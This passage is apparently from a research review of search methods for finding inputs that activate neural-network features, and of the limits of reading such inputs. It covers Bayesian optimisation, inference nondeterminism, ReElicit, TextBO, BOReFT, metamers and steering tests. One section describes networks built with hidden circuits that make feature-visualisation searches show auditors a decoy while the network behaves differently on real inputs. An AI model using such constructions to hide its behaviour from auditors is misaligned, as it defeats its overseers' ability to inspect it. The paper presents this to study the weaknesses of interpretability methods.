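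The surrogate's calculations take little time compared with the measurements in a brain experiment, but on a network they can take longer than the evaluations they are meant to save. The work needed to fit an ordinary Gaussian process to n scores grows as n³, so fitting 3,000 scores takes over three million times as much work as fitting 20. The standard loop repeats the fit after every evaluation. A researcher could use that time to test more inputs.

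Fast evaluations also make up for weaknesses in a search method. One run of Evolutionary Prompt Optimization tests 76,800 variants of a prompt, which would take almost 18 days at the scanner's speed. If a run gets stuck at a local maximum, the researcher can start another from a different prompt a few minutes later.

### Rounding errors and sampled text

A network doesn't tire or get bored, and its weights stay fixed while researchers study it. With exact arithmetic, it would return identical activations for the same input. But computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, whereas 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010.

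*LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, and that graphics processors split long sums differently depending on the batch size. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations when the server is handling more or fewer other requests.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured these differences in three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size typically altered the activation vector at the end of the prompt by 0.5% to 1.3% of its length. Float16, which keeps three more binary digits, reduced the difference about eightfold. With 32-bit numbers, two of the models almost always gave identical results. The differences showed no drift, since increasing the batch size from 4 to 16 changed the activations no more than increasing it from 4 to 8.

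The effect on a single feature is usually smaller still. If the error pointed in a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, its typical size along any one feature would be 1/64 of its total length, or at most about 0.02% of the length of the activation list. This estimate is too low for some features, because Khatri found larger errors along the directions in which activations vary most. Even so, the errors are much smaller than the noise in fMRI, which was roughly as large as the response in the film experiment.

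Rounding errors also differ from measurement noise in that they can repeat exactly. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports no difference when the same batch ran twice. Switching from single prompts to batches of eight shifted the scores of answer options and changed the answers to 5 or 6 of 225 questions, depending on the method. Averaging identical runs therefore doesn't reduce the error. Researchers can keep the batch size fixed during a search, or use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such an option for SGLang, a program for running language models.

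Small errors matter most when a result depends on a threshold. Khatri trained simple classifiers on the activations and found that changing the batch size or number format reversed 0.076% of their classifications at the end of the prompt. An input near the edge of a feature's activating set could move into or out of the set in the same way.

Generating text has a similar threshold at every token, because the model has to choose one token over another. In bfloat16, changing the batch size gave a different first token for 2.1% of prompts, and by the twentieth token 25% of the texts differed. No texts differed with 32-bit numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, even though it always chose its most probable token.

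These differences can affect a score that depends on long answers. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the accuracy of a small reasoning model on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of 7 to 13 percentage points across computing set-ups. The standard deviation was below 3 points for a model that does not write out long reasoning.

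When a score is a probability, the size of its error depends on its value. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models with different batches and found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied very little. The formula that converts a model's raw scores into probabilities partly explains this. If a token's raw score rises by a small amount δ, its probability p rises by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 but only 0.01δ at p = 0.01. A search for a hidden trigger usually starts where the probability of the triggered behaviour is close to zero. Rounding changes the score very little there, but so do improvements to the prompt.

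Scores vary much more when the model draws its tokens at random, as chatbots usually do, or when researchers test each prompt in several contexts. Fixing the random seed makes the text largely reproducible. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens then matched between two computers. But a fixed seed gives only one random draw, and a prompt that scores well on that draw may do worse on others. To estimate the average score, researchers have to run the model repeatedly, and halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

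*BOReFT* (Agarwal, Angell and colleagues, 2026) shows that such scores meet some of the usual assumptions of Bayesian optimisation. Each score equals the true average plus an error with mean zero, and very large errors are no more common than under a suitably wide Gaussian distribution. The typical size of the error can still differ between inputs, whereas the usual surrogate assumes that it is constant.

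### One backward pass and one measurement

An fMRI observation and a forward pass through a network each give one score, but in the network a backward pass also gives the score's slope for every number in the input. The backward pass takes a small multiple of the forward pass's computation, however long the input is. For an image generator's code of 4,096 numbers, the two passes give one score and 4,096 slopes. Getting the same information in a scanner by changing one number at a time would take 4,097 observations, or almost 23 hours, even without repetitions to reduce the noise.

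The third premise is therefore false for an image network whose weights are available. It is partly true for text, because slopes poorly predict the effect of replacing a whole token.

A gradient does not rule out Bayesian optimisation, since the surrogate can use it too. *Discretization-free Knowledge Gradient Methods for Bayesian Optimization* (2017) describes the standard approach. The gradient of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so scores and slopes follow one joint distribution. The usual formulas for the prediction and its variance still apply if the list y contains the slopes as well as the scores. The covariances come from differentiating the kernel. For a squared-exponential kernel with σ_f² = 1 in one dimension, the covariance between the score at x and the slope at x′ is

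k(x, x′) (x − x′)/ℓ².

With one noise-free evaluation at x₁, which gives a score y₁ and a gradient g, the surrogate becomes

m(x) = k(x, x₁) [y₁ + g · (x − x₁)]

σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, x₁)² [1 + d²/ℓ²],

where d is the distance from x₁. The bracket in the first formula is a straight-line extrapolation from the measured point, and the kernel fades it out with distance. Without the gradient, the bracket would contain only y₁, and the term d²/ℓ² would disappear from the variance. The table gives the standard deviation in both cases.

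| Distance from the measured point | Score only | Score and gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Half a length scale | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| One length scale | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Two length scales | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The gradient makes nearby predictions much more certain but has hardly any effect two length scales away. This holds in any number of dimensions if the gradient is complete, so one evaluation can reduce uncertainty in every direction around a point.

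This could help with the misleading estimates from token swaps. In the earlier example, where the score is x − x² and the current token is at 0, the slope wrongly predicted a gain of 3 for a token at 3. A Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 would predict a gain of 0.03 with a standard deviation of 1, which correctly reflects how uncertain the gain is at that distance. For the token at 0.2, it would predict 0.196 with a standard deviation of 0.03, close to the true value of 0.16. Using this on real prompts would require a measure of distance under which nearby tokens affect the score similarly, and the embeddings may not provide one.

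Wu and Aoi (2017), in *Exploiting gradients and Hessians in Bayesian optimization and Bayesian quadrature*, found that derivatives rapidly reduced uncertainty about both the response surface and the surrogate's hyperparameters. They also had to deal with a numerical problem that had affected earlier methods. The covariance matrix can be almost impossible to invert accurately, so small rounding errors become large errors in the prediction.

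The table also grows quickly. With n evaluations and d slopes each, it has n(d + 1) rows and as many columns. After 100 evaluations of a 4,096-number code, it would have 168 billion entries and occupy 1.3 terabytes. *Bayesian Optimization with Gradients* (2017) keeps only the slope in the most useful direction, so the slopes add one row per evaluation instead of 4,096. Makrygiorgos, Ip and Mesbah (2025), in *Towards Scalable Bayesian Optimization via Gradient-Informed Bayesian Neural Networks*, replace the Gaussian process with a neural network trained to match both the scores and the gradients.

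A Gaussian process can estimate a gradient from the scores alone when the gradient can't be measured, as *The Behavior and Convergence of Local Bayesian Optimization* (2023) explains. The MindPilot image search followed a surrogate's gradient in this way. The Gaussian process also estimates how uncertain the gradient is, so the search can reduce that uncertainty by taking more measurements around a point before it moves.

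Surrogates that use gradients are most likely to be worthwhile when each pass through the network is slow, as in a very large network with a long input. If a pass takes milliseconds, a researcher can usually learn more by following the plain gradient from many starting points.

### A space in which neighbours respond alike

In experiments with volunteers, researchers could arrange a small set of stimuli so that neighbouring stimuli would probably produce similar responses. A neural network's inputs have no such ready-made arrangement. For images, the codes of an image generator provide a usable space to search, and a search using rescaled Gaussian processes can improve on its starting points in thousands of dimensions.

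Bayesian optimisation is harder with text. A standard text-embedding model can convert each prompt into a list of numbers, but *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why fitting the surrogate to these lists fails when evaluations are scarce. Each list contains thousands of numbers, too many to fit with a few dozen scores. Compressing the lists keeps the properties in which texts differ most in general, which may have little to do with the score. And when the acquisition function selects a point in the embedding space, that point still has to be turned into a prompt. *TextBO* (Kang and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) raises the same difficulty. Different prompts have different hidden states, so a state determines its prompt in principle, but converting an arbitrary point back into text remains very hard.

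Smoothness depends on the score as well as the space. A sparse feature can jump from zero to a high activation when one word changes. A score averaged over hundreds of questions usually changes more gradually, because a small change to a system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message) affects only some of the answers. Averaging over so many questions makes a score slow to measure, but often makes it better suited to a surrogate.

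### Reading the whole state and setting it directly

An electrode array records dozens of neurons out of billions, and each point in an fMRI image combines the activity of a great many cells. In a network with available weights, a researcher can record every activation for every input. Each run then gives a score for every feature, so inputs tested in a search for one feature also provide data about all the others. The zebrafish experiments shared this advantage on a smaller scale, because the microscope recorded all the neurons in view.

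Full access also allows a more informative score. Spike counts from an electrode don't show how close a silent neuron came to firing. In a neural network, researchers can measure how close an inactive feature is to becoming active by leaving out the sparse autoencoder's threshold, as Shabalin and colleagues did. But even when they can record everything, researchers still need imperfect tools such as sparse autoencoders to choose which direction is worth targeting.

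The sixth premise is not strictly true even of brains, since electric current or light can change neural activity directly. Steering sets a network's activations, and is much easier and more exact than either of these methods.

Researchers can learn what a state causes by steering, but they still need to search the inputs to learn when it occurs. If strengthening a feature makes a model refuse requests, they know that the feature can cause refusals, but not which prompts activate it or whether any ordinary prompt activates it that strongly. A prompt may not even be able to produce the altered state, as Mishra and colleagues proved for steered states in general.

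### Where evaluations become expensive again

Measuring a feature's activation on one token takes one run of the model, but many other scores take far more. Suppose a researcher wants a system prompt that keeps a feature active throughout a long task in which the model writes and runs code. If one attempt takes ten minutes and the researcher averages over twelve attempts, each score takes two hours of running time, and 30 scores take 60 hours.

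The exact gradient is also unavailable, even with access to the weights, because backpropagation cannot pass through the choice of a discrete token or through an outside program. It therefore cannot calculate how the system prompt affects text the model writes later. Human ratings are similarly slow and have no gradient.

Models with hidden internals can also drift. Karvonen and colleagues describe large differences between companies' versions of the same model, Kimi K2. By a rough measure of tool use, some versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version. They also describe an error in Anthropic's servers that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. Anyone searching for prompts during those weeks would have been measuring a changed system.

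In these situations, most of the original conditions hold again. Four recent systems use or imitate Bayesian optimisation to reduce the number of evaluations: ReElicit (Lin and colleagues), TextBO, BOReFT and active capability evaluation. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) presents the last of these, which is designed to map a model's strengths and weaknesses.

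| System | What the search chooses | Score | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReElicit | a system prompt | accuracy on 250 or 500 questions | 30 |
| TextBO | a prompt for an image generator | simulated viewers' ratings of the advert | 50, after 5 starting prompts |
| BOReFT | a change to a hidden state | quality of the word or molecule produced | 500 |
| Active capability evaluation | a mathematical skill to test | accuracy on about 109 problems | up to 39 |

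#### Building a small space of prompts

ReElicit uses a language model to build the space that the surrogate needs. Given the prompts tested so far and their scores, the model proposes a few properties that might matter, such as how strictly a prompt fixes the format of the answer. It then rates every prompt from 0 to 1 on each property, with the scores hidden so that they cannot influence the ratings. ReElicit generates several sets of properties and keeps the one that best predicts held-out scores.

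A Gaussian process fitted to the ratings then selects five new points in the space. The language model writes a prompt for each point, rates it, and revises it if the ratings are too far from the intended ones. After measuring the five new scores, ReElicit repeats the procedure and can replace the properties.

Lin and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from an imperfect space. Let f be the true score and f̂ its best approximation in the chosen space. They assume that the score is smooth in some ideal set of coordinates, and that the chosen coordinates are never further than η from the ideal ones. Then f and f̂ differ by at most BLη for any prompt. B limits how complicated the true score can be, and L limits how strongly a small error in the coordinates affects the surrogate's representation of a prompt.

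Suppose the search finds a prompt p whose approximate score is within δ of the best possible approximate score. If p⋆ is the truly best prompt, then

f(p⋆) − f(p) ≤ [f̂(p⋆) + BLη] − [f̂(p) − BLη] ≤ δ + 2BLη.

For example, if the approximation is never wrong by more than 2 percentage points and the search ends within 1 point of the approximation's best value, the chosen prompt is at most 5 points worse than the best one. More searching can reduce δ, but only better properties can reduce the rest of the error. In practice nobody knows B, L or η, so the bound is useful for understanding what can go wrong but can't be calculated for a real search.

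On each of ten sets of questions, with 30 runs per set, ReElicit's final score was the best or not significantly different from the best. It was clearly ahead of the other four methods on logical expressions, with an average accuracy of 76.8% against 71.9% for the next best. On five sets, another method had a slightly higher average. ReElicit matched or beat each other method in 78% to 85% of direct comparisons across all sets and runs.

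Lin and colleagues also ran a test that the fMRI experiments lacked. They replaced the acquisition function with random choice in the same space, and the results were clearly worse. The adaptive choice therefore contributed something beyond the language model's ability to write good prompts. However, the same questions guided the search and provided the final scores, so some of the improvement may be specific to those questions, though this applies to all the methods.

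Active capability evaluation builds its space from text embeddings. A language model listed 78 mathematical skills and wrote 8,529 problems to test them. Afkanpour and colleagues embedded the skill descriptions and reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, so that related skills mostly lay close together. A Gaussian process then predicted a model's accuracy on untested skills.

Afkanpour and colleagues wanted to map the whole surface, so their acquisition function considered only uncertainty. One rule tested the skill with the most uncertain prediction, while another tested the skill expected to most reduce uncertainty across all the remaining skills. When they applied both to OpenAI's o3-mini, prediction errors fell at a similar rate, but the second rule reduced the surrogate's uncertainty faster. Lower uncertainty with similar error is a modest advantage, and it could also mean that the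 surrogate's uncertainty estimates were too low. The main experiments did not include random choice, so they do not show how many evaluations the adaptive choice saved.

The measurements are noisy too, because each skill has only about 109 problems. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points, even if the problems and marking contain no errors.

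#### Searching hidden states instead of prompts

BOReFT avoids the difficulty of turning points into prompts by changing a hidden state directly. Its search space consists of codes b, each a list of 64 numbers. A code changes the hidden state at one position in one layer to

h′ = h₀ + Rᵀb,

where h₀ is the same for every code and R is a table of weights. The rest of the model continues from h′ and writes an answer. Before the search, Agarwal and colleagues train R and the other parts of the method on examples, so that each example has a region of codes that tends to produce it and points in between tend to produce related answers.

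In one test, the task was to find a hidden word. The only feedback after each guess was the similarity between the guess's embedding and the hidden word's. Agarwal and colleagues trained the space on 3,072 words and tested five hidden words from outside that set, with three sets of starting guesses for each. BOReFT found the hidden word in 8 of the 15 runs, and the next best method found it in 3.

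Ordinary Bayesian optimisation over a fixed list of the training words found none of the new words, since they were not on the list. But for hidden words that were on the list, it needed the fewest guesses of any method. If researchers can list all the plausible inputs in advance, searching that list may therefore work better than searching a learned continuous space.

Results for molecules were mixed. The score was the predicted probability that a molecule acts on a certain protein. For one protein, BOReFT's best molecule scored 0.94, compared with 0.42 for the next best method. For another, its average result was 0.65, while a method that simply showed a language model earlier attempts and their scores reached 0.97. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the training examples may have limited which high-scoring molecules the space could produce. More searching cannot fix such a limit, just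 as it cannot correct badly chosen properties in ReElicit.

#### Imitating an acquisition function

TextBO uses a language model instead of a Gaussian process to choose which advert to evaluate. Before each evaluation, the language model proposes five edits to a prompt, and an image generator draws an advert from each edited prompt. The language model then compares the adverts in pairs and keeps the prompt that produced the winner. TextBO repeats this five times, so it generates 25 adverts for every one it evaluates.

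Kang and Yoganarasimhan argue that this procedure resembles an upper confidence bound. Suppose the language model's estimate for advert i is μᵢ + ξᵢσᵢ, where σᵢ is its uncertainty and ξᵢ is a random number from a standard Gaussian distribution. Among N adverts, the largest ξ is usually close to q, the value that each ξ exceeds with probability 1/N. Choosing the advert with the highest estimate is then similar to maximising μ + qσ, the upper confidence bound with κ = q. Because q rises from 0.84 for five adverts to 2.05 for 50, comparing more adverts leads to more exploration.

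The proof applies in the limit of very many candidates and very small edits, so an experiment with five candidates is far from meeting its conditions. The proof also assumes that the language model's estimates vary more for adverts the model is less certain about. If its estimates for an unusual advert are wrong but consistent, σ is small and the search will avoid that advert instead of exploring it.

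In tests with eight fictional products, a language model simulated survey respondents and rated adverts from 1 to 5. TextBO raised the average rating by 0.39, compared with 0.32 for GEPA, a method that revises prompts after written feedback, a 23.5% larger gain for the same number of evaluations. But the same model also compared the adverts, so its comparisons may have reflected the respondents' preferences without needing evaluations. Both methods used this model, but TextBO used it far more often. When Kang and Yoganarasimhan used different models for the two roles, TextBO still beat the best of 64 initial adverts, but they did not include GEPA in this test.

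They also extended GEPA with TextBO's repeated edits and comparisons, and tested the result on three sets of tasks for AI agents. After 7,500 evaluations, the average score had risen by 8.87 points, compared with 5.43 for GEPA alone. These tests support using more computing time to select candidates before a resource-intensive evaluation, but they do not show that the selection works because it approximates Bayesian optimisation.

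### Activations as the score

All four systems score a model's output rather than its activations. BOReFT comes closest to working with activations, but it sets the internal state and scores the output, the reverse of searching for an input that produces a chosen state. The methods don't require the score to come from the output. ReElicit needs only one number per prompt, which could be a feature's average activation over several hundred conversations.

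None of the four studies compares Bayesian optimisation with gradient search on the same internal features at an equal budget, and the main benchmarks of search methods for networks do not either. Wang and Ponce left Bayesian optimisation out of their comparison of optimisers for image units, while Graham and colleagues and Cardoso and colleagues tested gradient-guided swaps, beam search and prompts written by a language model.

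The result of such a comparison would depend on how it measured the computation each method used. Counting evaluations would favour Bayesian optimisation by ignoring the time spent on the surrogate, but it would also favour the gradient by counting a forward and a backward pass the same as a forward pass alone. Total computing time would be a fairer measure for scores that take a single run. For scores that average many long runs, the number of runs would matter more, and the comparison would need random choice in the same space as a baseline. Bayesian optimisation has its best chance with these scores, because the surrogate's calculations take little time compared with hours of running the model, and an exact gradient is usually unavailable.

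## What the strongest input shows about an internal pattern

Whichever search method they use, researchers usually take the strongest input to show what an internal pattern represents. If a search ends in a picture of feathers, they call the pattern a feather feature. This inference depends on three assumptions that can fail independently. It assumes that the search found the strongest input in the whole input space, that this input resembles the ordinary inputs that activate the pattern, and that the pattern's activation reflects what it does in the rest of the network.

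### The shape of the surface around a peak

A search may run out of time before it reaches a peak in the response. To check, an experimenter can vary the final input in several directions and see whether the response falls. Wang and Ponce (2022) did this in macaques in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*. After evolving a picture for a site in the visual cortex, they took the three directions in which the generator codes had varied most during the search. They laid a grid over a hemisphere in that three-dimensional space, with the evolved picture near its centre, and showed the monkey the picture generated from each grid point.

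Wang (2023) reports these experiments in detail in *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds*. The search significantly raised the firing rate in 79% of 91 attempts. Firing mostly fell off smoothly in all directions around the end point of each search. A bell-shaped function explained a median of 72% of the variation in 110 maps, where noise limited the maximum to about 88%. The peaks were narrower in later visual areas, where searches also took longer to converge. A search of fixed length is therefore more likely to stop before reaching the peak for neurons in these areas, whose preferences are the hardest to guess.

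A later study by the same researchers, *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, repeated the check with BigGAN, which generates realistic images of objects. After searches that had raised firing strongly, 52% of the directions that significantly changed a neuron's firing gave a bell-shaped curve and 12% gave a ramp. After weaker searches, 25% gave a bell-shaped curve and 36% gave a ramp. A ramp suggests that an image further along that direction would make the neuron fire more.

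These checks can show that a search reached a local peak, but a higher peak may exist elsewhere. The hemisphere is a two-dimensional surface in a 4,096-dimensional space. When Thompson and colleagues repeated their search on one language-model neuron, some runs ended far below the best run.

If the search finds a lower peak instead of the highest one, the input there still activates the feature, so its content is enough to produce that response. The only claim the researcher loses is that no other input activates the feature more strongly.

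### Predicting responses to ordinary inputs

Even a genuine peak can mislead if it lies far from the inputs the network normally receives. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic pictures help people predict responses to photographs. They used Inception V1, an image classifier, and made the synthetic pictures with the gradient method of Olah and colleagues. In each trial, participants saw two photographs, one from the top and one from the bottom of a unit group's activation range, and picked the one they thought activated the group more. As a guide, they also saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, either all synthetic or all photographs.

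Ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with the synthetic guides and 92% with the photographs. Without a guide, they did little better than chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with synthetic guides and 91% with photographs. When the guide was only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

The synthetic pictures helped, but less than the photographs, which need no optimisation. One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage, because the test images were also photographs from the extremes of the activation range. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should describe how units behave on natural inputs. This is a good answer if the goal is prediction, but people can predict well for the wrong reason. Suppose a unit responds to branches, and most photographs of branches also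 contain birds. A participant who thinks it responds to birds will still choose the right photograph in most trials.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared how Inception V1 itself processes the two kinds of image. They generated a picture for each class output, such as "cat", and correlated the activations it produced in every layer with those produced by photographs. They then rescaled the correlation r:

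similarity = (r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different).

Here r_synthetic compares the synthetic picture with photographs of its own class, r_same compares photographs within a class, and r_different compares photographs from different classes. A value of 1 means that the network processes the synthetic cat like a photograph of a cat. A value of 0 means that the network's response to the synthetic cat is no closer to its response to cat photographs than its response to photographs from other classes is.

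The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. The result is convincing for class outputs and for this way of making pictures. They tested class outputs because the correct answer is known, so the test does not measure the mismatch for features in the middle of a network.

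Newer methods such as VITAL try to reduce it by matching a picture's activations to those of real images. They should do better on the similarity test partly because of this matching, so a good score would be weaker evidence that their pictures represent the feature correctly.

### Why a peak guarantees so little

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose behaviour at the peak has nothing to do with their behaviour on photographs. One construction combines a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and a small classifier E whose output is 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic pictures. With a large constant k, the new unit is

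A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)).

When the input is a photograph, unit A gives the same output as unit F. During a search, it gives the same output as unit D instead, so the search produces a picture of a doughnut. Adding such a circuit to every class output in Inception V1 lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could use such circuits to mislead an auditor who relied on synthetic pictures.

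Their other construction needs no classifier. It adds a component that stays at zero until a unit's activation exceeds anything observed on natural images. Searches usually go well beyond that level, so the added component determines the result. With this change, searches on all 512 units in one layer of a second network produced almost the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change. Nobody would expect such a component to arise by accident, but it shows that a network's normal performance does not constrain what a unit does above its natural range.

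A theorem in the same paper generalises the point. Suppose someone knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them. Guessing the midpoint of those activations for every other input gives an error of at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no other rule guarantees a smaller error, because two functions can share both extremes while one stays near its minimum almost everywhere else and the other stays near its maximum.

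The theorem covers the worst case, and real units can be much more predictable. Borowski's participants did better than chance, and the neurons in the tuning experiments responded smoothly around their peaks. A low enough limit on how quickly the activation can change would allow some predictions even under the theorem. Measuring the fall-off around a peak gives a rough estimate of that limit, but only for the region measured.

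The inputs that activate a neuron least can matter too. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes neurons in macaque V4 whose least activating images are as coherent as their most activating ones and contain particular contours, colours or textures that suppress firing. Searching only for the strongest input would miss these suppressive features.

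### Inputs that match inside the network but not to people

Even a true peak need not be a single recognisable picture. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from noise and followed the gradient until the activations in a chosen layer matched those produced by a photograph. They call the resulting input a model metamer. If the match is exact, h(x) = h(x′), then v · h(x) = v · h(x′) for every direction v, so every feature in that layer, and everything the network computes from the layer, is the same for both inputs.

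People saw the metamers and chose among 16 categories. They usually recognised the object in metamers from early layers. Their answers were close to chance for metamers from the last layers of ten standard image networks, although the networks still classified these correctly. Many of these images looked like noise. Networks trained without category labels gave similar results, as did two speech networks tested with 793 possible words.

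A photograph that drives a late-layer feature to its peak can have a noise-like counterpart that activates the feature equally. A search may return either one, depending on the penalty the researcher adds. Feather and colleagues tested this by adding a smoothness penalty to the search for metamers of AlexNet. People recognised the resulting images more often, although the network had not changed. Recognition improved more when a network was trained on images designed to mislead it, but people still found the late-layer metamers harder to recognise than photographs.

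Metamers show that a "dog" feature also responds to inputs that people would never call dogs, and that a tidy picture may be tidy because of the penalty. They do not show that the feature responds to something other than dogs in ordinary photographs. Other networks often failed to recognise the same metamers, which suggests that each network has its own set of equivalent inputs. *MAME* continues this work with an adaptive search for metamers guided by people's perceptual judgements.

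Two different prompts to a language model are almost surely never exact metamers (inputs that produce the same internal state). But they can activate one feature equally even if they have nothing else in common, so gibberish can score as highly as a sentence. This may be a smaller problem for short optimised prompts, since Cardoso's raters found most of the highly activating gibberish clear.

### What the feature does downstream

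The search measures how an input affects a feature, but not how the feature affects the output. Dana Arad and colleagues found in 2025 that features which clearly reflect a pattern in the input rarely have a clear effect on the output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, cite this result and examine how a feature's label can fail. They labelled features from the texts that activated them most, then added c times a feature's direction to the model's activations at every token. Researchers often test a label at only one value of c, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied c in both directions.

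One feature in Gemma 2 2B was labelled as relating to disclaimers, such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Without steering, 35 of 36 answers to introspective questions contained a disclaimer. With steering at c = −200, a magnitude about a quarter of the typical length of the activation list, 22 of 36 did. All 36 steered answers were also written in the first person plural ("we"), compared with 2 without steering. The text remained as varied as normal.

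The label predicts the drop in disclaimers but not the change to "we", so it leaves out part of what the direction does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the new voice as replacing the disclaimer, but their figures imply that 22 of the 36 answers contained both.

A disclaimer feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B contradicted its label more directly:

| c | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
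| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Strengthening the feature should have produced more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. But at +500, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. Only 12 of the 96 answers at that setting were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering, so damage to the text may partly explain the missing disclaimers. The Gemma result is more reliable, and it shows that the label was incomplete rather than wrong.

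Testing features one at a time can also miss what they do. Weakening any one of three Qwen features, with labels about philosophy, disclaimers and wonder, left a recipe for tomato soup intact. Weakening all three at the same c sometimes kept the recipe's layout but filled it with meaningless codes, so these features help to write recipes, although their labels don't suggest it. A strict test found such codes in 7 of 72 answers across all prompts, and in none of 360 when the researchers weakened other sets of three features by the same total amount.

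It is unclear how common such cases are. A screen of 50 Qwen features found no further clear example, but at the settings that changed the model's style, its text was already breaking down. The labels came from the study's own set of answers, and a larger collection of text might have revealed the second voice. Steering also shows only what a direction can cause, which may differ from what the feature causes at its usual strength.

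### What a search adds to a collection of examples

Collected examples are still not sufficient. Wang compared images using a perceptual distance on which two random photographs differ by 0.56 on average. In a set of 50,000 photographs, the average distance from a photograph to its nearest neighbour was 0.36, while neighbouring pictures on the grid around an evolved peak differed by only 0.09. The gaps between photographs were sometimes wider than a neuron's entire hill, and in those cases a researcher could not have traced the hill with photographs. The evolved pictures and their neighbours also reached higher peak firing rates, averaging 229 spikes per second compared with 145 for the best photographs.

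A search also gives causal evidence about the input, because it changes the input and measures the effect. It can therefore separate the effects of things that usually occur together in a collection, such as birds and branches.

Making inputs look natural can make it harder to tell what a feature responds to. A generator trained on photographs of birds on branches may draw both, even if the feature responds to only one. A weaker penalty on unnatural images separates the two better but may return noise. Researchers can get around this by editing the resulting image. If the feature's activation is 8 for the full image, 7.5 without the bird and 1 without the branch, the feature responds mainly to the branch.

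Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic pictures to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with natural examples. The same advice seems right for text. An optimised prompt is a good source of hypotheses about a feature, and researchers can then test those hypotheses on ordinary text and near misses.

### A feature with two unrelated triggers

A single unit can respond to several kinds of input. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a face unit that responds to both human and lion faces. They warn that the nine images that activate a unit most strongly may all be of one kind, and that searches from different random starting images often converge on similar results. Agreement between searches is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to only one kind of input.

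Two pictures that look different can also activate a neuron through the same feature. In the 2026 experiments on neuronal tuning, the researchers used two image generators at once to search for the picture that made each neuron fire most. For one site in the inferior temporal cortex, one generator produced a brown curved surface and the other produced a bird-like animal on grass. Both pictures led to about the same firing rate, and the bird's neck had the same curved edge as the surface. The researchers also mapped which parts of the pictures best predicted firing. These maps were more alike for the same site (median correlation 0.13) than for different sites (0.004).

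They take this as evidence for shared local features rather than unrelated triggers. The difference is statistically clear, but the median correlation of 0.13 is low, and some sites had negative correlations. Shared features probably explain many of the pairs, but some individual neurons may still respond to unrelated triggers.

Now suppose a language model's feature does have two unrelated triggers. Legal contracts activate it up to 10 and recipes up to 9, and 98% of random starting prompts lead the search to contracts. A single search will almost certainly return a contract, and even 60 independent searches have about a 30% chance of never finding a recipe (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30).

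The usual checks would not reveal the mistake. The contract is at the highest peak, and the response falls off smoothly around it. The contract also looks like ordinary text, and the strongest examples in a corpus are contracts too. Steering would show how the feature affects the output, but not what else activates it. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a contract and one in 100 contains a recipe, recipes cause 99% of the feature's activations. Someone who saw the feature activate and concluded that the conversation was about a contract would nearly always be wrong.

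## Mapping all the inputs that activate a pattern

Finding every trigger of a feature is a different task from finding its strongest input. From the same response surface, a researcher may want the peak, the whole surface or the activating set. The peak is a single input. An estimate ŝ(x) of the whole surface should have a small average error over all of X. The activating set is

A = {x in X : s(h(x)) > c},

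where c is the chosen threshold. A perfectly known surface would supply the other two answers, but it takes the most measurements. The activating set needs fewer, because an input that scores about 9 when the threshold is 5 needs no further measuring, even if its exact score is uncertain.

DiMattina and Zhang describe separate designs for finding a neuron's best stimulus, for fitting a full model of the neuron, and for tracing an iso-response surface, which joins all the stimuli that produce the same response. If the response changes continuously, the surface at level c is the boundary of the activating set. One experiment they describe traced these surfaces for neurons in the primary visual cortex, using colours that drove the retina's three types of cone by different amounts. It revealed differences that would not have been visible from each neuron's best colour alone. Half of the neurons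 had flat surfaces, as they would if they simply added up the cone signals. The others had curved surfaces, some cup-shaped, which means that the neuron responded only to a narrow range of colours.

### A peak search on a small grid

The table gives a feature's activation for 25 inputs, arranged so that neighbouring inputs are similar. A simple search measures only the values in bold.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
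|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **6** | **8** | 5 | 1 | 0 |
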